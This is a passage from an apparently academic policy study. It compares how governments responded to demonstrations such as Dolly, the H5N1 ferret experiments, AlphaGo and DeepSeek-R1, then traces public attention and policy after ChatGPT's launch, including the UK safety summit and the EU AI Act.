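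Clinton could act so quickly because most of the policy already existed. As Clinton (1997) explained in *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, he had told the National Institutes of Health in 1994 not to fund the creation of human embryos for research, and Congress had since extended that ban. But the existing rules did not explicitly cover embryos meant for implantation and did not apply to every federal agency. The memorandum closed both gaps. The Los Angeles Times judged its effect more psychological than immediate.

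The advisory commission had existed since 1995, so Clinton did not have to create one. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licensed work on embryos, was an even stronger venue. *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* reports that the authority soon declared that the technique needed a licence, which it would not issue for treatment.

Clinton's bill was much less successful than his memorandum. Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, but members disagreed about whether to forbid cloning embryos for medical research too. In 2001 and 2003, the House passed bills banning both, but the Senate passed neither. Of the thirty countries surveyed in *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004), seven had no national legislation on cloning, including the United States, although some of its states had laws.

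Their survey also shows that the cloning of babies was easy to restrict. None of the thirty countries had adopted a law or guideline that permitted it. Countries agreed much less about cloning for research, which seventeen did not permit and as many as thirteen may have permitted. A likely reason is that hardly anybody stood to gain from cloned babies, whereas scientists and patients had hopes for the research. Dolly did not prompt all of these laws. Austria, Germany, Iceland, Spain and Sweden still relied on legislation from before 1997, and some of the newer laws elsewhere had replaced older ones.

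### The bird flu experiments

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in flu research. Officials had feared such a change for years. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. The US government had funded both projects.

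The two teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, began to review them in October. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board was mainly concerned about deliberate misuse, and at first treated the danger of a laboratory accident as secondary. The board therefore framed the issue as one of security, in which the papers might serve as instructions for a weapon.

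In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues responded with a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, and the pause eventually lasted about a year, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes. The pause was possible partly because so few people did this work that most of the leading laboratories could sign one letter.

The biosecurity board had also published a proposal for permanent oversight in June 2007, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that successive administrations had still not officially responded when the controversy began. On March 29, 2012, about six months after the Malta conference, the government adopted a policy that required federal agencies to review the research they funded on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. This sequence is strong evidence that the experiments opened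 a policy window, because the government had not acted on the same idea for more than four years.

The attempt to keep the details secret failed. The board reversed its advice at the end of March after reading revised versions of the papers, and both had appeared in full by the end of June. Supporters of publication argued that the findings would help scientists watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds. The board had no power to restrict the journals, and only the restriction on funding agencies survived.

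American rules on such research have since become much stricter, but other events make it hard to credit the ferret experiments. A funding pause in 2014 followed several safety lapses in federal laboratories. The possibility that the COVID-19 pandemic had started in a laboratory later changed the politics again. In May 2025, one day before a new oversight policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, which NIH describes in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 28, 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible.

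### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. Many experts had expected such a result to take another decade. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. Go originated in China more than two thousand years ago, so the defeats had a meaning in East Asia that they lacked in the United States.

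South Korea reacted first. Two days after the Seoul match ended, the government announced that it would spend a trillion won, then about $860 million, on AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said that the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials had reportedly been planning part of the programme, a research institute involving several large companies, before the match, so AlphaGo probably affected the timing of the announcement more than its contents.

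China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, sixteen months after the Seoul match and eight weeks after the one in Wuzhen. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan. It also called for laws and ethical standards, but it mostly covered research, industry and talent. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo the country's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, and many Western accounts have repeated the comparison.

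The comparison is plausible for public interest and business investment, but weaker for the plan. The Chinese government had included AI in its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, eight months before the first match. The Chinese Academy of Engineering also began studying what it called "AI 2.0" that year, and several ministries issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016. A national strategy with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 is very unlikely to have been prepared in the eight weeks after the Wuzhen match.

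Two White House reports on AI, published in October 2016, were a competing influence. One was a research strategy, and Chinese officials could treat both as evidence that a rival government was organising its work on AI. The authorities also restricted live coverage of the Wuzhen match inside China, so they were evidently not relying on it to build support for the plan. AlphaGo may have helped the plan's advocates persuade senior officials, but the dates alone cannot establish this.

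### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million, although this excluded earlier research and equipment purchases. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Shareholders lost money, but hardly anyone treated their loss as a harm the government should remedy.

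The dominant frame was again a race. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump said it should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. But the administration had adopted its competitive policy before the markets reacted. On the day of R1's release, Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety for unrelated reasons. On January 23 he ordered his staff to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The plan was published in July as *Winning the Race*.

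DeepSeek was still useful to people who wanted to influence the plan. In its submission to the White House in March, OpenAI wrote that R1 showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It used this to argue for federal protection from state AI laws and the right to train models on copyrighted material, both of which it had other reasons to want. Both sides of the debate over export controls, which limit the chips American companies may sell to China, also cited R1. Supporters said it made the controls more urgent, while critics said it proved that they did not work.

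The release did quickly lead to some restrictions. On January 24 the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service on January 30, and Texas banned it from government devices the next day. In February two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from federal government devices. All of these measures dealt with foreign access to data, and none limited what American companies could build. The device bans followed the example of earlier bans on the Chinese-owned app TikTok.

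### Nanotechnology had no Sputnik

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a new technology that a government took up without a focusing event. In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, Rob DeLeo, the lead author of the disease study discussed above, distinguishes problems that are already causing harm from "anticipatory problems", which people expect to cause harm later. His three cases are nanotechnology, pandemic flu and climate change.

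DeLeo thinks indicators are the most promising way to get officials to act early. He tells Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, that planning for bird flu depended on counts of cases and deaths, without which officials would have been working almost blindly. Such counts matter only if somebody persuades officials that they indicate an emerging crisis. For nanotechnology, nobody had a reliable count of people who had become ill. Analysts could count products and research grants, but these measured the industry's growth.

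Fears about the technology were nonetheless common. In 2000 the software entrepreneur Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating machines could cause disaster. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) noted that the US government was spending more than $400 million on nanotechnology in 2001, and found the official promises as extreme as Joy's prediction. They wanted social scientists to work alongside engineers from the start, so that concerns could influence the research before products reached the market. Part of that idea became law in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. Fisher and Mahajan describe the act as an attempt to balance international competition with concern about risks.

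The political scientist Christopher Bosso was unimpressed by the share of federal nanotechnology spending that went to research on risks. *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016) reports that research on environmental, health and safety risks received $91.6 million of the $1.7 billion spent in 2010. That was nearly three times the 2005 figure, but still only about 5% of the total. Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated nanomaterials mainly under a 1976 chemicals law. It learned little when it asked companies to volunteer information about their materials in 2008 and 2009.

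Bosso attributes this to lopsided incentives, because a new technology's benefits usually appear long before its risks. He concludes that fundamental reform is unlikely without a crisis. His paper contains a partial exception, because Congress amended the 1976 law as he was finishing the paper, and there had been no nanotechnology disaster. Chemical companies and environmental groups had both come to want a change, partly because of the new materials. The amendments were modest, as Bosso says, but they show that slow agreement among organised interests can sometimes replace a focusing event.

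Public controversy alone did not substitute for a focusing event. France had fierce arguments and militant protests over nanotechnology between 2005 and 2009, but *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports that these had subsided by 2013. Bosso expects no lasting movement to form around nanotechnology, because it reaches the market as drugs, pesticides or electronic components, and different groups watch each of these. A movement around AI would face a similar difficulty wherever AI's effects depend on how people use it.

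### Promotion and restriction

The five demonstrations differ in how quickly officials responded and in what they were prepared to do.

| Demonstration | Winning frame | Already available | Main venue | First official act | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | A race with the Soviet Union | Aeronautics agency, satellite programme, failed education bills | Congress and the president | Hearings after one month | NASA and federal aid to education |
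| Dolly, February 1997 | Morality, then safety | Limits on embryo research | The president | Request for an ethics review within days | Federal funding ban, but no national law |
| Bird flu in ferrets, September 2011 | Security | Oversight proposal from 2007 | Federal advisory board and funding agencies | Review after about one month | Year-long pause and oversight of funded research |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 and May 2017 | National competition | Chinese AI programmes from 2015 | China's State Council | South Korean funding two days after the first match | Chinese national plan, with uncertain influence from AlphaGo |
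| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | A race with China | AI action plan already ordered, TikTok bans | White House, states and regulators | US Navy warning after four days | Stronger case for competition, limits on DeepSeek itself |

These cases are famous partly because governments acted afterwards, so they cannot show how often a harmless demonstration leads to policy. A fair count would have to include the many releases, like GPT-3, that governments mostly ignored. The cases do confirm that visible harm is not required. The evidence is strongest for the education act and the 2012 oversight policy, where a proposal had been stuck for years and then moved forward within months, and for Clinton's memorandum, which cited the sheep as the reason for it. It is weakest for China's plan and the American action plan, which were both already under way.

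In every case, officials could use an existing proposal, programme or rule. A familiar fear also made the demonstration easy to understand. People could worry about a Soviet attack without learning about rockets, or object to a cloned child without learning cell biology. Assessing the ferret experiments did require expertise, but the biosecurity board's members had it, and the public already knew that flu could kill millions.

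Some of these cases do involve earlier visible harm. The US government created the biosecurity board in the years after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. Clinton set up his bioethics commission in 1995, on the day he received a report on secret Cold War radiation experiments on Americans. So the effect of a harmless demonstration on policy may depend on institutions that earlier harm helped create. Britain's embryo authority originated instead in a medical success, the birth of the first "test-tube baby" in 1978, but Parliament did not pass the law establishing it until 1990.

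Three of the five demonstrations led mainly to promotion, and the other two to restriction. The kind of decision is more informative than the count. Promotion produced two major American laws after Sputnik and a national strategy in China. The federal restrictions after Dolly and the ferret experiments were conditions on government money, which the executive branch could impose without a vote in Congress. Congress did not pass the ban on human cloning that Clinton requested.

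This pattern makes political sense. A programme that promotes a technology creates grants, contracts and jobs, and the people who expect to receive them will lobby for it. A restriction burdens people who are already organised, and it seldom has such eager supporters. How a breakthrough is framed also depends on who made it. Sputnik and DeepSeek came from rivals of the United States, so slowing down would have seemed like letting the rival win. Dolly came from Britain, which Wolfensberger uses as his example of an unthreatening ally, and Americans felt free to respond with a ban.

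Demonstrations do not always favour promotion. Restriction succeeded when few people wanted the forbidden activity, or when the government was paying for it and could stop. Neither condition describes the most capable AI systems very well. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and private investors pay for most of their development, so a president who wanted to restrict them could not simply withhold research grants. He would need a new law or existing authority over the companies.

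## What did ChatGPT's release do to public attention, and did the attention fade?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, on November 30, 2022. GPT-3 had at first been open only to approved developers, and it was still a paid service aimed mainly at developers after OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. ChatGPT was free and available through an ordinary web page. A million people signed up within five days, and an estimated 100 million were using it two months later. News coverage of AI multiplied over the following months. In the Netherlands, where researchers tracked it through 2023, coverage of ChatGPT itself rose and then declined, but interest in AI in general does not seem to have returned to its earlier level.

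### Who joined the conversation, and when

The most detailed record of the first weeks comes from Twitter. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users in 117 countries posted between the launch and February 1, 2023. They used an OpenAI language model to classify each tweet as positive, negative or neutral towards ChatGPT, and to infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles. When they checked a sample of the tweets by hand, the model had classified 87% correctly. It could assign an occupation to only about three in ten users.

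About half of the tweets were neutral and 31% were positive. The number of tweets dropped in mid-December, stayed lower until the new year, and rose again in January, after OpenAI announced a waiting list for a paid version and Microsoft announced an investment in OpenAI. Attention recovered within nine weeks, following business news about a product that people already had.

About 20% of the users joined the conversation about ChatGPT in the first 12 days. Rauchfleisch and colleagues take this as a sign of strong early interest, but 12 days is roughly a fifth of the period they studied, so new users were arriving at a fairly steady rate. Users whose jobs required programming skills tended to join early, while those whose jobs required a lot of writing tended to join late. People in mathematical occupations were more likely to be positive about ChatGPT, and people in writing occupations less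 likely. On December 10, for example, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors responded angrily, complaining about ethics and the devaluation of creative work.

The Twitter conversation became more critical over the two months, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that this happened because the participants changed. Later arrivals were less positive than earlier ones. This is good evidence that newcomers contributed to the shift, but early enthusiasts may also have changed their minds, because the analysis did not follow the same people over time. In Downs's third stage, the public loses its enthusiasm as it realises the costs. On Twitter, much of the scepticism seems instead to have come from people who had never been enthusiastic and had more to lose.

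Rauchfleisch and colleagues call the launch a focusing event, but they use the term for an occasion when the public works out what a technology means. Their study is evidence about public attention but not about the policy agenda, because they did not examine what officials were working on. They also describe the launch as a carefully staged spectacle, which seems too strong because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and asked users for feedback.

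### The rise in news coverage

Journalists were slower than Twitter users. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, reviewed the first six months of coverage in *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. According to the review, news organisations noticed the chatbot early, but online coverage only "really started to pick up" in January and February 2023. Around that time, BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a related chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google announced a competitor, Bard.

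American television began to run nearly daily stories about chatbots at about the same time. Business channels covered them more than general cable news channels did, and CNBC covered them most, so ChatGPT was largely a story about companies and their rivalry. In April, about half of the voters in a Fox News poll still said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, measured the increase in AI coverage on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, which are based in the United States, Britain and India. They gathered 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. Their abstract says that media attention rose tenfold, but the monthly average in their results rose a little more than sixfold, from 132 articles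 to 842. Even that may be somewhat too high, because they found the articles through Google and saw signs that its search results favour recent pages.

The increase varied by outlet. Forbes, which already covered AI more than any other site, published over six times as much about it after the launch, while BuzzFeed published about three times as much. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection came from before the launch. ChatGPT thus brought AI to some large audiences that had previously heard little about it.

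Ryazanov and colleagues also examined how often the articles associated AI with danger, using software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or somebody being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%. But because there were many more articles, the averages imply that the number with such a label rose from about 300 to more than 2,200. An ordinary news reader was therefore much more likely to come across a story that linked AI with danger.

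Two coders then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other put the figures at 31% and 67.5%. In the remaining sentences, AI was neutral or was helping against some other threat. The later sentences dealt more with AI-assisted fraud and abuse, and vague or unspecified threats became about twice as common.

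Not all of this can be attributed to the chatbot. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and prominent researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Both warnings came within six months of the launch, and one of the largest increases Ryazanov and colleagues found was in the words "warn" and "warning". ChatGPT may have given the people who issued these warnings a larger audience, but the coverage data cannot show how much, and Ryazanov and colleagues claim no causal effect.

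### Looking for a panic

Sociologists use "moral panic" for a short period of intense public hostility towards something whose threat people exaggerate. New media have often prompted such reactions, and some commentators expected ChatGPT to prompt one too. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested this in the Netherlands in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*. They analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites between January and October 2023, and surveyed the same panel of adults about it four times. The number of respondents fell from 1,212 to 750 over the four surveys.

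The respondents who had heard of ChatGPT also rated its likely effect on society on two seven-point scales. One ran from no effect (1) to a large effect (7), and the other from making society worse (1) to making it better (7).

| Survey round, 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Average expected size of effect | Average rating, worse (1) to better (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
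| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

People learned about ChatGPT very quickly, and news coverage helped. Dubèl and colleagues estimated that people who had not heard of ChatGPT had a 54% chance of learning of it by the next survey round if their usual newspapers and sites covered it heavily, and a 45% chance if those sources covered it lightly. Some respondents may also have learned of it from the survey itself, and people who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology than average.

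Opinions changed much less. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards expecting harm. They were most pessimistic in the spring, around the time of GPT-4 and the open letter, but by autumn the average had returned to its starting level. The tone of the Dutch articles was also stable, though the share of negative sentences fell. People whose usual news sources were more negative about ChatGPT did not become more negative themselves, although the data covered only which outlets people usually read, not which articles.

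The number of articles rose and then fell, which looks like a small version of Downs's issue-attention cycle, but awareness of ChatGPT kept rising while coverage fell. People do not forget ChatGPT when newspapers write less about it, and by autumn many had probably tried it.

Dubèl and colleagues offer several explanations for the missing panic, including the possibility that it had not happened yet. Earlier panics about media were often about children, who did not use chatbots much in 2023. Worries about children did become prominent later. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A concern that had been about possible harm to an undefined group of people now involved a specific family with a grievance and a company to blame.

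### The tone of American news after successive releases

In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Paluch (2026) tested whether new model releases regularly changed how journalists felt about AI, as reflected in the tone of 14,752 articles from 14 American news outlets. He compared the trend in the 30 days before and the 30 days after three releases: GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT. Software scored each article's emotional tone from its word choice and compared hopeful with fearful language about the future.

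Across all outlets, only GPT-3's release was followed by a significant change, a decline in tone. None of the three releases had a clear effect on language about the future, and ChatGPT did not differ significantly from the two earlier models combined.

Even the decline after GPT-3 probably had little to do with GPT-3. The 30 days ended in late June 2020, before developers posted most of the demonstrations that made the model famous. That same month, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on selling facial recognition to the police. This gave journalists a grim AI story unrelated to GPT-3.

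Paluch's finding of no overall effect for ChatGPT also needs careful interpretation. After the launch, tone became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones, so the shifts offset each other in the average. The 30-day window ended in December, before online coverage picked up. Paluch also searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", which would have missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT.

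Paluch measured the tone of articles, not their number, so his results are compatible with the large increase in coverage. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) found that both positive and negative sentiment increased after 2022, in a sample of 22,230 articles from ten technology sites dating from 2006 to July 2024. An average could also be misleading for this reason, since it can stay much the same when both kinds of sentiment increase. Over the longer period, Paluch found that general news about AI became very slightly more negative each year, while its language about the future became slightly more hopeful.

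### Downs's conditions for fading interest

Downs named three conditions under which a problem is likely to go through his whole cycle. First, most people suffer from it much less than some minority does. The majority then has no suffering of its own to keep reminding it of the problem, as Simonpoli (2023) explains in a London School of Economics blog post on social issues such as racism. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being exciting.

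The first condition largely held for AI in 2023. Most people had suffered no obvious harm, although illustrators and writers could point to lost work, and teachers had to deal with essays that students had not written. But Downs's reason for the condition did not hold. People who are not poor can go weeks without thinking about poverty, whereas people who use a chatbot at work are reminded every day that AI exists, though not necessarily that it could be dangerous.

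Downs's second condition clearly held, because AI benefited its users and their employers, as well as the powerful minority who developed it or held shares in its developers. Downs would expect support for restrictions to weaken once people noticed what they might have to give up. The tweets are consistent with this, since the people best placed to profit from ChatGPT were among its earliest and most favourable users.

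AI has not met the third condition, at least not yet. Downs's example of excitement was the American space programme. He argued that NASA had enough public support to keep its large budgets as long as it could stage ever more thrilling flights. After the Moon landing it had nothing nearly as exciting to offer, and repetition bored people. AI companies have so far avoided this problem. They compete to release systems that do something new, and anyone can try many of them on the day they appear.

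However, the excitement is mostly about the technology, and Downs was writing about interest in a problem. Even the enthusiasm in his second stage is about solving the problem, while much of the enthusiasm in December 2022 was about a chatbot that could write poems and computer code. AI could therefore stay in the news for years while attention to a particular risk, such as cheating in schools, went through the whole cycle and faded.

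Downs expected the environment to hold the public's attention for longer than most issues because he thought pollution threatened almost everyone and could be blamed on a small number of rich and powerful companies. People could also blame a few such companies for harm from AI, but experts disagree about whether AI threatens almost everyone.

### One cycle, repeated peaks or a higher level?

Attention to AI has generally risen in steps, with some decline between them, and it had already peaked before ChatGPT. A study that Ryazanov and colleagues cite in their review found that about 40% of the mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 were in articles from 2018. Another study they cite found that coverage in leading English-language outlets declined after that year. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* found that the number of articles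 on the technology sites it sampled jumped in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory in Seoul, and again after ChatGPT. Some of the earlier growth may only reflect editors' decisions to create an AI section, since the sample depends on those sections.

Attention also showed signs of declining after ChatGPT's release. Visits to its website fell by almost 10% in June 2023, according to the traffic analysts Similarweb. Some commentators wondered whether the novelty had worn off, though the start of the school holidays could also explain the drop. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users that November and 800 million in October 2025, so even if the novelty had worn off, use grew.

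In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who said they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in August 2023 and 47% in June 2025. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% to 52% between the first two surveys, and was still 50% in 2025. If Americans had gone through a single Downs cycle, the concern of 2023 should have subsided by then.

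Attention also peaked again after later releases. DeepSeek-R1 dominated the news for several days in January 2025. That March, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people flooded social media with family photographs redrawn in the style of a Japanese animation studio. Altman said ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour, compared with five days for its first million. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, much of the discussion was about users who missed the personality of the model it replaced, and the company quickly restored that model for paying customers. Claude Mythos brought another burst of attention in 2026.

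Public attention up to 2025 is therefore best described as lastingly higher, with repeated peaks. Some of the peaks, such as the one involving family photographs, had little to do with danger. This description is less certain for 2026, because the most recent articles in Paluch's collection date from December 2024, and a survey question about how much people have heard only roughly measures how much attention they are paying now.

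The search term also affects whether attention appears to have faded. The Dutch study counted articles about ChatGPT, and the decline it found could partly reflect journalists writing about Bard and other competitors. A count of "ChatGPT" alone might show one cycle, while a count of "AI" might show steady growth.

### Public, media and government attention

Downs described the public's interest as a single curve. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* points out that he relied more on his own perception of events than on measurement. Researchers who have since measured attention find that different groups do not always follow the same curve. Dominique Brossard and her colleagues compared a decade of climate change coverage in two newspapers and found a cycle in the *New York Times* but not in France's *Le Monde*. In the bird flu cases that DeLeo and colleagues studied, Congress also seems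 to have reacted without much prompting from the press.

After ChatGPT's release, attention also rose and fell at different times in different places. Twitter users reacted within days, while online news coverage took about two months to increase. In the Netherlands, people were still hearing of ChatGPT for the first time in the autumn, when newspapers were already writing less about it. A researcher who looked only at tweets from the second half of December would have concluded that interest was fading, just before most of the news coverage began.

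Governments have more reason than newspapers to keep working on an issue after the excitement has passed. Critics of Downs argue that he neglected how new institutions sustain attention. He said that agencies and programmes usually survive the peak, but he gave less weight to how their staff then put the issue back in the news by publishing reports and holding consultations. The critics also object that he treated issues as separate, when one can raise or suppress attention to another. AI is linked to many other issues, so a dispute about copyright, exports to China or teenagers' mental health can now become a story about AI, even without a new release.

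People can also pay attention to an issue without considering it a priority. Nearly half of American adults had heard a lot about AI by 2025, but very few named it when the polling company Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. A member of Congress could reasonably conclude that constituents were interested in AI but would not base their votes on it. That leaves officials fairly free to decide what to do about AI and gives organised groups more room to influence them.

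## Which policies followed ChatGPT, and who used the opening?

In the three years after ChatGPT's launch, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, the European Union adopted rules for developers of general-purpose models, and President Biden issued a long executive order on AI that President Trump later revoked. California passed a safety law a year after its governor had vetoed a stronger one. Some of these policies were new, but others would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

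### What governments were already doing

The EU had been negotiating its AI Act since April 2021. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* examined 63 strategy documents that the US federal government collected between 2016 and 2020. It found little attention in them to focusing events or to indicators of social and ethical harm, and much more to economic and geopolitical concerns.

In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's launch, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force. Its principles include protection from discrimination by algorithms and the option of dealing with a human instead (Best, Robles and Mallinson, 2024, *The future of AI politics, policy, and business*). The same month, the administration restricted sales of the most advanced computing chips to China. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests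 the administration was "perhaps anticipating the release of ChatGPT". That seems unlikely, because the controls extended restrictions from Trump's first term and OpenAI put ChatGPT together only shortly before releasing it.

In July 2022, the British government had decided that existing regulators should oversee the uses of AI, not the technology itself. It told them to focus on real, high risks rather than hypothetical ones.

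### Britain's turn to frontier risk

ChatGPT did not change that policy at first, and Britain's first large response to it was mostly promotion. In a March 2023 white paper, the government acknowledged that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, might not fit its approach, but it called specific rules for them premature. It also announced a taskforce on these models that month, as Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities* reports. In April, the taskforce received £100 million to build up national capability and encourage wide adoption of safe models, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*.

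The emphasis changed within two months. On May 24, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives also argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. A House of Lords committee had proposed a similar summit in 2018, though mainly with ethics in mind.

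On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three executives signed it. Sunak announced the summit about a week later. In June he also put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had signed the March letter calling for a pause in AI training. He reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

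Sunak had political reasons to be interested, since he needed economic growth and wanted Britain to have a distinctive role after leaving the EU. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) cites observers who saw the summit as an attempt to regain influence and attract technology companies. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave a more modest explanation, saying that Sunak chose to focus on extreme risks to avoid duplicating the work of other forums. The Group of Seven was already writing a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. *Governance fix* (Ulnicane, 2024) counts that process and the British summit among the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI.

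Before the summit, Sunak pressed other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*). The phrase appeared in slightly altered form in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which had 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the EU. The UK government also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

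None of this required companies to do anything. Sunak said developers should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not rush to regulate. In February 2024, his government predicted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models, but again postponed them. The Labour Party promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto and won the election that July, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

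*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concludes that the UK changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, framed as a threat from AI to humanity as a whole, and that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a form of power in its own right. The sequence of events supports Cheung's account of the framing, which Britain's new institute also reflects. But regulation changed less, since the same agencies were still applying mostly the same laws. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) had argued that talk of extinction should not displace more ordinary problems, such as the damage that machine-made content may do to journalism and public debate, but those problems received little attention at Bletchley.

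### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

Regulating general-purpose AI systems was already on the EU's agenda when ChatGPT launched. France had circulated draft duties for these systems in May 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) notes that in late 2022 the EU's member states proposed applying some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. They adopted this position on December 6, six days after ChatGPT's launch.

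ChatGPT made the issue more urgent, and the European Parliament went further than the governments had. In April 2023, twelve Members of the European Parliament (2023) who worked on the act promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" and asked for a global summit on AI. The Parliament included such rules in its negotiating position that June. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act* attributes them to the political urgency ChatGPT created, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says the chatbot's rapid adoption caught European policymakers off guard.

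The main policy entrepreneurs were the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. The legislative procedure was already under way, which gave them an unusual advantage. They only had to persuade others that a law based on how people use AI would miss the companies that build the underlying models, not that Europe needed an AI law in the first place.

Those companies had been lobbying since before ChatGPT. In September 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The most effective opposition came late, and much of it was European. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. President Emmanuel Macron openly sought exemptions for developers such as Mistral, a Paris start-up that publishes some of its models for anyone to use. A former digital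 minister under Macron was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

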